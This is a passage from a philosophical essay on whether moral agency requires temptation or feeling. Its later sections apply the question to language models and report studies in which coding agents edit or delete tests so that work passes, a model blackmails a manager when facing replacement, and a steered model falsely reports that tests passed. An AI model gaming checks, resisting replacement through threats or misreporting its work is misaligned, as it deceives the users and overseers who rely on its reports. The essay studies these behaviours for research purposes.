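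The second capacity is having moral concepts. Toddlers act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents, because they lack the concept of wrongness. She says that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Equality and democracy are morally important concepts that have no particular feel. Pain does have a particular feel, but we also have a third-person concept of it, which we use whenever we talk about other people's pain. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes people's behavior. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

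The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares the concept of wrongness to the concept of red, and imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the colour of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she misses the connections between colours and moods, and that a being without moral emotions would miss something similar about wrongness. Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and why, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of red. A critic could still say that her concept depends on people who can see. But people often depend on others for their concepts, and someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still promise not to cut down the elms.

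### Semler on reasons and understanding

Semler divides the third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, into three parts. Suppose a man can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would not. He has to notice the possible injury, treat it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his plans because of it. It must also be true that he would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different. Semler argues that a robot could meet all these conditions. It might recognise pain from a description or from activity in someone's brain, and it could help a stranger because it believed that helping was right and wanted to do what was right.

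Véliz would say that the robot still doesn't feel the pull of these reasons. Semler accepts that people often feel it, and that it helps them act well and quickly. But people also make moral decisions in a detached way, and sometimes have to act against their feelings. Semler says that if we learned that no feeling had influenced a woman's long series of sensible moral decisions, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. A critic could reply that the woman's feelings first taught her what to care about. This is probably true of most people, but it concerns how they came to respond to reasons, and a robot might come to do so in another way.

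The fourth capacity is moral understanding. Someone might follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding why its rules are right. Semler borrows a test from Alison Hills, her other supervisor. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

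Critics have often replied that understanding requires empathy. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes representing another person's state of mind from sharing the feeling, and uses the case of psychopaths to argue that moral agency requires sharing it. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that other defects in their reasoning may explain their failures. She also points out that people understand wrongs they have never suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and people can see why an octopus's suffering matters even though nobody knows what it feels like to the octopus.

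But all these people have felt *something*. Véliz holds that we must have some sense of what pain is, though we need not have experienced every kind. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She asks critics to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt a little pain would help anyone understand morality in general.

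The second half of this challenge is harder to answer. Having felt pain may well help someone understand why cruelty is wrong. It is less clear how it helps anyone understand why Ben should leave the money, since the members might never miss it. The theft would be wrong because the money belongs to them and they trusted him with it, and Ben's double can explain both points. So even if Véliz is right about cruelty, a being without feeling might understand some wrongs and not others.

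Semler shows that experience has no obvious place in the usual lists of what a moral agent must be able to do, so anyone who requires it needs a separate argument. As she acknowledges, her argument does not refute theories on which responsibility itself depends on emotions. She also does not show that anyone could build her robot.

### Acceptance and limits

In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack the mental states that intentional action requires. She also thinks that even a moral agent without consciousness would be unsuited to certain roles in the moral community.

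Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a related conclusion by another route in *Artificial Persons*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person counts as a full member of society if she has the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person, with claims of its own on others. This goes further than Semler, who leaves open whether her robot would be a moral patient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current systems have these capacities, and they expect that designers would have to build them in deliberately. The capacities would also have to last, so a system that ran for a few minutes could hardly be a person, though it might feel something in that time.

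Rawls's conception of the person limits their conclusion. The conception is political in that it avoids disputed claims about the mind, so that citizens who disagree about them can all accept it. Someone could therefore agree to treat an artificial system as a person and still doubt that it understood what cruelty is.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, is more cautious. He proposes that an AI system has an ethics of its own if it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. He does not require consciousness for this, but leaves open whether moral responsibility requires it. He compares two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people attributed its win to brute calculation, but after AlphaGo defeated the best Go players, professionals began to study its moves and credit it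 with insight. Lu thinks a system's moral behaviour could likewise become too original to explain as rule-following. A weakness of this comparison is that an original Go move can be judged by whether it wins games, but ethics has no equivalent test to show whether an original moral principle is a mistake.

### The holy will

None of Semler's four capacities is a capacity to be tempted. James might have wanted to add one, since he defined moral action as action in the line of the greatest resistance. The best argument against adding it comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which describes a "holy will". Such a will has no desires that conflict with the moral law, so it always does what is right of its own accord. Kant thought God has such a will. Human beings have inclinations that can oppose the law, so they experience it as a command. Kant held that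 a holy will is under no commands, because it makes no sense to tell someone he ought to do what he is already certain to do.

A holy will can still act for moral reasons. If it gives more to the poorer of two people because she is poorer, it would have given more to the other if he had been poorer. It responds to reasons and understands them at least as well as Ben does, without ever having had anything to resist. Anna's case alone could not prove that this is possible, because she was not tempted by the cash box but has presumably been tempted by other things.

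Some definitions count as moral agents only those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, which excludes Kant's holy will because it is not under any demands. But it would be strange to deny that a being is a moral agent because it acts too well. Campbell might object that nobody is responsible for an act unless she could have done otherwise. If he is right, a holy will is not responsible for what it does, and so is not a moral agent in the full sense. Even then, it would be disqualified by its inability to do wrong rather than by its lack of temptation, since people can do wrong through carelessness without being tempted.

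So moral agency does not require temptation, but a being with contrary desires needs some ability to resist them. Suppose Ben could see that stealing was wrong, but this never stopped him from taking anything he liked. He would recognise moral reasons without being able to act on them. For a being whose desires sometimes oppose moral reasons, resisting those desires is therefore part of responding to moral reasons rather than a fifth capacity.

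One can also consistently accept both Semler's conclusion and the phenomenal account of temptation. Her robot would then be a moral agent that could never be tempted, because it felt no desires. It would still lack a holy will, since it could do wrong by misjudging a situation or by pursuing bad aims its builders had given it.

### Restraint in animals

A moral agent need not be tempted. Resisting temptation might still be evidence of moral agency, but restraint alone proves little. When a sensor detects someone's hand between a lift's closing doors, one mechanism overrides another and the doors reopen, but nobody thinks the lift is an agent. Ben's restraint is better evidence because it depends on his reasons. If he found out that the fifty pounds was a repayment the club owed him, he would stop holding back.

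Many animals can hold back from food. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported an experiment in which six cuttlefish could either eat a piece of raw prawn at once or wait for live shrimp, which they preferred. Each animal's longest wait was between 50 and 130 seconds. When they could see the shrimp but had no way of getting it, they took the prawn without waiting, so loss of interest in the prawn does not explain the waiting.

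Chimpanzees also seem to manage their attention. In 2007 Theodore Evans and Michael Beran offered four chimpanzees sweets that kept piling up until the animal took them. The chimpanzees held out for longer when they had toys to play with. They also played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach, which suggests that they were distracting themselves. Sweets close by may just have made them restless, and handling the toys may have happened to help. But if they were distracting themselves, they were doing much the same as Ben does when he turns his back on the box.

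These experiments are good evidence of self-control, meaning holding back from a smaller reward to get a better one, but not of moral struggle. The prospect of more sweets held the chimpanzee back, and taking them early would have wronged nobody. The chimpanzee may not even have been tempted in the strict sense, which requires a judgement that taking the sweets was wrong or a resolution to wait. It might have resolved to wait, but it might also have preferred, at each moment, to wait a little longer.

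Consciousness does not give an animal moral judgement. A chimpanzee very probably feels a strong pull towards the sweets, but feeling it more strongly would not enable the animal to make a moral judgement about them. The double, by contrast, has the judgement but no feelings. So philosophers disagree about whether animals are moral agents for reasons that have little to do with experience. Floridi and Sanders allow that animals can be moral agents, because their concept of moral agency requires no mental states. Semler denies this, though she does not require consciousness either.

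Better evidence would come from an animal that left another's food alone when it had nothing to gain and no punishment to fear. Even then, it might be acting from affection, as Huckleberry Finn did when he protected Jim, rather than from a judgement about what was right.

### When nobody knows whether a system is conscious

People might have good evidence of conflict and restraint in an artificial system without knowing whether it feels anything. Suppose engineers establish that a system had an active tendency towards some act, that it judged the act wrong, and that this judgement stopped it from acting. Under any of the three accounts of temptation, the engineers could not conclude from this one episode that the system was a moral agent, because they would also need to know how well it understood moral reasons and responded to them in other situations. If Himma or Véliz is right, they would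 need to know whether it was conscious too.

The accounts differ over what the engineers could say about the episode itself. In the table, "Unknown" means that the engineers would be no more entitled to deny the statement than to assert it.

| Statement about the system | Dispositional account | Mixed account | Phenomenal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of its tendencies held another in check. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
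| It was tempted. | Yes | Unknown, because it may have no tendency to feel a pull | Unknown if temptation requires felt desire; otherwise yes |
| It resisted a temptation. | Yes, because its own judgement stopped the act | Unknown, because it may not have been tempted | Unknown if either temptation or resistance requires feeling |
| It went through a moral struggle. | Yes, because a moral judgement opposed the tendency | Unknown | Unknown |
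| It found the act hard to resist. | Yes, if the tendency was strong | Yes, if "hard" refers only to the strength of the tendency | Unknown, if "hard" describes how resisting felt |

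## What would show temptation and restraint in a language model

The engineers in that table already knew that the system's own judgement had stopped it from acting. With language models, finding such a conflict is the hard part. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, continues a text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a vast amount of mostly human writing, and then train it to write the part of a helpful assistant. The model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different responses. If it can also edit files and run programs, people call it an agent.

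On the dispositional account, a model's behaviour in many situations could establish that it has opposed tendencies, but not that both were active on one occasion. Its written reasoning can help show that both were active, because a model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and those words affect what it writes next. Internal measurements could help most, because researchers can also change an internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. If they found one active state that favoured a forbidden act and another, a judgement against the act, that stopped the first, the model would fit the functional definition of temptation.

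Behaviour and measurement could reveal a model's tendencies to act and attend, but not whether it has any tendency to feel a pull, which the mixed and phenomenal accounts require. A written report of a pull is evidence of feeling only if a feeling helped to cause the report. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, separates three questions about an emotional state: what it is like, what it causes, and how it relates to other states. Evidence about what a state causes doesn't establish that anyone feels it, unless one already believes that feelings are functional states.

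### A coding agent and a forbidden shortcut

The figures in this example are invented. A coding agent is told to make a program pass a set of tests without editing them. Engineers run it 100 times in each of three conditions. It edits the tests in 2 runs without pressure, 30 under a tight budget, and 5 under the same budget with a reminder not to edit them.

With 100 runs in each condition, the differences between 2 and 30 and between 30 and 5 are much too large to be due to chance, though the difference between 2 and 5 could be. So the budget brings out a tendency to edit the tests, and the reminder counteracts it. Ryle used this kind of evidence to establish a person's inclinations.

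But in the 95 runs where the agent had the reminder and left the tests alone, it could have been like Ben every time or like Anna every time. The next table, also invented, gives two explanations that fit the same results.

| Explanation | Condition | Runs in which the agent considered editing | Runs in which the rule then stopped it | Runs in which it edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reminder strengthens restraint | Budget | 60 | 30 | 30 |
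| The reminder strengthens restraint | Budget and reminder | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| The reminder keeps the shortcut out of view | Budget | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The reminder keeps the shortcut out of view | Budget and reminder | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The reminder may strengthen restraint, in which case the agent resists the shortcut in 55 runs. It may instead keep the agent from considering the shortcut, perhaps by turning its attention back to the program it is supposed to fix, so the agent has nothing to resist. Counting edits can't distinguish these two explanations. A third possibility is that the agent is equally inclined to edit in every run, and the random choice of words determines whether it does.

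To find out, the engineers would have to examine what happens during the runs. If the agent writes that it could edit the tests but that the rule forbids it, they have some evidence that it considered the shortcut. Not mentioning the shortcut is weaker evidence that the agent didn't consider it, since written reasoning can leave things out. A better method would be to weaken the rule's influence on the agent just after the shortcut has come up. If the rule had been restraining the agent, some runs that would have ended honestly should now end with the agent editing the tests.

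Real agents do take such shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) includes coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, cheated 54 per cent of the time on one set of these tasks, although the instructions were worded to discourage it. Agents also cheat in different ways. In one comparison of three commercial agents in *EvilGenie* (2025), only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file.

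A low rate of cheating may mean only that the tasks were easy. An agent that can easily pass the tests has little temptation to tamper with them, so leaving them alone doesn't show restraint. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks, with three runs of each combination. More models tended to attempt cheating on the harder tasks, and the two tasks on which none did were among the easier ones. *EvilGenie* reports that newer models cheated less, but notes that the cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

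### What models write about themselves

People's answers to a self-control questionnaire predicted their progress towards their goals months later. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (*The Personality Illusion*, 2025) looked for a similar connection in 12 language models that had been through assistant training. The models filled in questionnaires about personality and self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer to agree with the user.

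About 24 per cent of the links between a self-described trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5 per cent significant, so the self-descriptions were probably related to behaviour. But only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, and guessing would give 50 per cent. We therefore can't safely infer self-control from most of these models' claims to have it. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 per cent of its links in the predicted direction.

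Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, one pair per request. They compared the results with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The commercial models' self-ratings were fairly coherent, and their closest matches included the android Data from *Star Trek*. The open-source models' self-ratings were noisier and sometimes contradictory.

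Two members of the team also searched developers' documents for the traits each model was supposed to have. Obedience was among the most common. The team then compared the self-ratings with known failures. Models that rated themselves as precise made things up, those that rated themselves as kind flattered users, and failures by agents contradicted their claims to be obedient. Prama and colleagues conclude that the same training produces the ratings and shapes the behaviour. The comparison is loose, since a generally careful person also makes mistakes, but it gives little reason to treat a self-rating as a measurement of the trait.

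Human writing is full of people who say they were tempted, struggled and nearly gave in. After an honest run, a model might write "I was tempted to edit the tests" because a conscientious narrator would say so at that point in the story. Having learned to say this from human writing doesn't by itself discredit the report, since Ben also learned the word "tempted" from other people. To be evidence of temptation, the report has to depend on the state it describes.

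Researchers can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by changing a state and seeing whether the report changes. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) cites an experiment in which Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asked the model about its own states. Under the best conditions, the most capable models identified the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. So a model's reports sometimes depend on its internal states, but too rarely for a single report of a struggle to be reliable.

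### Reading and changing internal states

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in these activations that corresponds to a concept, often by comparing the average activations for two kinds of text. They can then measure how strongly the pattern is present. They can also "steer" the model by adding the pattern to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

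Many temptations offer a smaller reward now in place of a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how a small model, Qwen3-4B, represents such choices. A simple classifier distinguished short-term from long-term preferences in the model's activations with 99.2 per cent accuracy. Steering the model multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

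Yet the model chose badly when it had a deadline. It could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive before it, but the model picked the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the two options in the prompt. So a concept can be easy to read in a model's activations without guiding its choices well. If researchers found a pattern for "editing the tests is forbidden", they would still have to show that it restrained the agent.

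Work on emotion concepts comes closer to temptation. Sofroniew and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes Claude trying to write a function to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and faded once the shortcut worked. On similar tasks, steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it. In some cases, Claude cheated under steering towards "desperate" while writing in a composed, methodical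 way, so an observer who read only its text would have missed the state affecting it.

In another experiment, an early version of the same model played an email assistant. It learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the manager in charge was having an affair. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero.

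Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, ran experiments much like the invented one. From 1,774 stories about everyday tasks, none of which involved cheating, they built an activation pattern for a task going badly. They tracked this pattern in models working on impossible coding tasks. In Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, but hardly rose in the runs without cheating. Subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern cut cheating on one task from 97 to 39 per cent of runs, and adding it on another task raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent.

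The runs to compare with Ben's evening are those in which the model did not cheat. In 73 per cent of them, the pattern at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs. But the pattern tracks how badly the task is going, which is different from being drawn to the shortcut. A student whose exam is going terribly may never think of copying, and these runs may likewise not be cases of restraint.

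Steering did not clearly produce restraint either. With a moderate amount of the pattern subtracted, Qwen still identified the tests as impossible and kept trying honest fixes for longer. With twice as much subtracted, it never cheated, but it had largely stopped detecting its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after a message that the test had failed. Not cheating in this state may not show restraint, since Ben would also have left the money alone, without having to restrain himself, if someone had convinced him that the box was empty.

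The results also depend on the model and the dose. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was high in honest failures as well as in cheating runs, so it didn't distinguish them. In Qwen, the natural rise before cheating was only about a tenth of the dose that raised cheating to 87 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern can affect cheating, but not how much it does so without intervention.

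Qwen justified editing a test with the kind of excuse James's drunkard makes, such as that the test contained a typo. James thought that a drinker who kept calling his drinking by its proper name would probably be saved, but GPT-OSS-20B wrote after 23 failures that it "might cheat", and then did.

### Emotions and the vocabulary of emotion

The patterns may reflect how people write about emotions rather than anything like an emotion in the model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a test with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, so "bank" gets the same list whether the sentence is about money or a river. Averaging these lists over a story was enough to identify its emotion, even when the writer had avoided naming it. For example, a story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife contains many words that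 often appear near "desperate".

Sofroniew and colleagues expected simpler methods to find similar structure. They have better evidence from prompts in which only a number changed. When a user claimed to have taken larger doses of a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose became dangerous, so the model must have combined the number with the rest of the message. Steering also changed what the model did, which a word list could not explain.

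Zare replies that even steering doesn't settle the matter, because a model uses concepts of emotion to predict text. Changing those concepts will change the text, just as changing a novelist's notes about a character will change the plot. Goldenberg and Gross add that human emotions reorganise attention, speed up decisions and change what a person is ready to do, often for as long as the emotion lasts. They find no such reorganisation in Claude and would want to see it before saying that Claude has functional emotions.

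Temptation doesn't require an emotion, so we can leave some of this dispute aside. Desperation might only make the shortcut more attractive, as Ben's overdraft makes the money more attractive. But the requirement that attention change applies to temptation too, because a tempting inclination keeps bringing the act back to mind, so a pattern that merely made "cheat" more likely as the next word would not be enough.

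### The model or the character

Sofroniew and colleagues compare a language model to an author and the assistant to a character in a novel. The emotion patterns fit this comparison because they track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. When Claude writes a story, they track the characters' emotions, and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. A novelist can write about Ben's evening without wanting fifty pounds. So perhaps the assistant has the conflict and the model only writes about it, or perhaps nobody has it.

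The comparison works less well when the assistant is an agent. A coding agent that edits a test changes a real file, whereas the money Ben takes in a novel is fictional. An actor who stole from the audience while playing a thief could not blame the character, because he has aims of his own and could have stopped. People disagree about whether a language model has any aims apart from those of the characters it plays.

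Researchers could test part of this question by having one model play several characters and seeing which tendencies change. A tendency to edit the tests belongs to the character if it appears when the model plays an anxious trainee but not a strict auditor, and to the model if it appears in every role. Han and colleagues found something like the second pattern. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly any more likely to give in to a user's opinion. Still, an instruction to be agreeable creates a much less developed character than one that developers build through training.

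Zare doubts that current models have a lasting character, and cites evidence that the values they express become less stable as a conversation gets longer. If Zare is right, we shouldn't call a model continent in Aristotle's sense, since continence is a settled state. But a person can act from greed once without being greedy, and a model might likewise resist a temptation once without being continent.

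### Two outputs or one divided agent

A model might also produce two statements that disagree without the model being in conflict. Agolli considers this problem for epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while believing that one's evidence does not justify it. In the main example, an agent correctly concludes from a program's code that an attacker could exploit it. A reliable evaluator then warns, mistakenly this time, that investigations like this one are usually faulty. The agent accepts the warning but still believes its conclusion.

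Agolli argues that an agent may do better by sometimes going against its own verdicts. For example, an agent's self-assessment might produce warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions, of which 100 are well reasoned and 900 are not. The agent gains a point for each well-reasoned conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each of the others. If it always gives way to the warning, it keeps nothing and scores 0. But it may also have an internal signal that is unavailable to its self-assessment and is present for 95 of the well-reasoned conclusions and 45 of the others. If it keeps only those 140, it scores 50. Training a model never to go against its own verdicts might therefore make it worse, as Huckleberry Finn would have been worse if he had turned Jim in.

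Agolli counts the conflict as real only if the agent uses the belief as a premise in further reasoning and acts on it, and the adverse judgement affects what the agent reports and checks. A model that merely gives opposite answers to two differently worded prompts is not akratic. Researchers could test whether the belief and the judgement are separate states by intervening on them. Changing the signal should change whether the agent keeps its conclusion, but not its verdict on that conclusion. Changing the evaluator's record should change the verdict, but not whether the agent keeps a conclusion when the signal is strong. Agolli does not claim that any current system has this structure.

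A similar experiment could be run on the coding agent. Strengthening the pull of the shortcut should make the agent edit the tests more often while it still judges that it must not. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues provide partial evidence of this pattern. In their study, moderate steering changed how often Qwen cheated but not whether it recognised that the tests were impossible. However, recognising that a test is impossible is different from judging that one must not edit it.

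Temptation also requires the two states to affect each other. If researchers found two states that never did, they would not have found a struggle.

### Conflict without a reliable report

Researchers may one day find that a model has both an inclination to take the shortcut and a judgement against it, that both are active in the same run, and that the judgement stops the act. If this also happened reliably across different tasks, wordings and characters, a dispositional theorist would say that the model had resisted a temptation, whatever it wrote. If it wrote that editing the tests had never crossed its mind, that report would be mistaken, like the man's denial that he buys his newspaper at the mirrored stand in order to look at himself. On this account, a model that wrote pages about its agony but had no such states would not have been tempted.

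This is a good reply to the worry that models repeat what people have written about temptation, because the evidence no longer depends on the model's statements. It is also a partial reply to the problem of the character. If the same conflict controls the agent's actions in every role, it is hard to dismiss as part of one character's story.

The reply depends on finding a state that deserves to be called a judgement. A rule in the instructions might reduce editing as mechanically as a sensor reopens a lift's doors. The agent's restraint would be better evidence of judgement if, like Ben's, it depended on reasons. The restraint should disappear if the user explained that a test contained a mistake and asked the agent to correct it, but not just because the budget got tighter. For the struggle to be moral, the agent would also have to treat the edit as wrong, perhaps because it would deceive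 the user.

A phenomenal theorist can accept all these measurements and still ask whether the model felt anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings do not imply subjective experience. A state that builds up with each failure, pushes the agent towards cheating and then subsides does some of what a felt pull might do in a person, but so would the states of Ben's unfeeling double. Inferring a felt struggle from such a conflict would require a theory of which processes involve experience, and experiments on cheating can't provide one.
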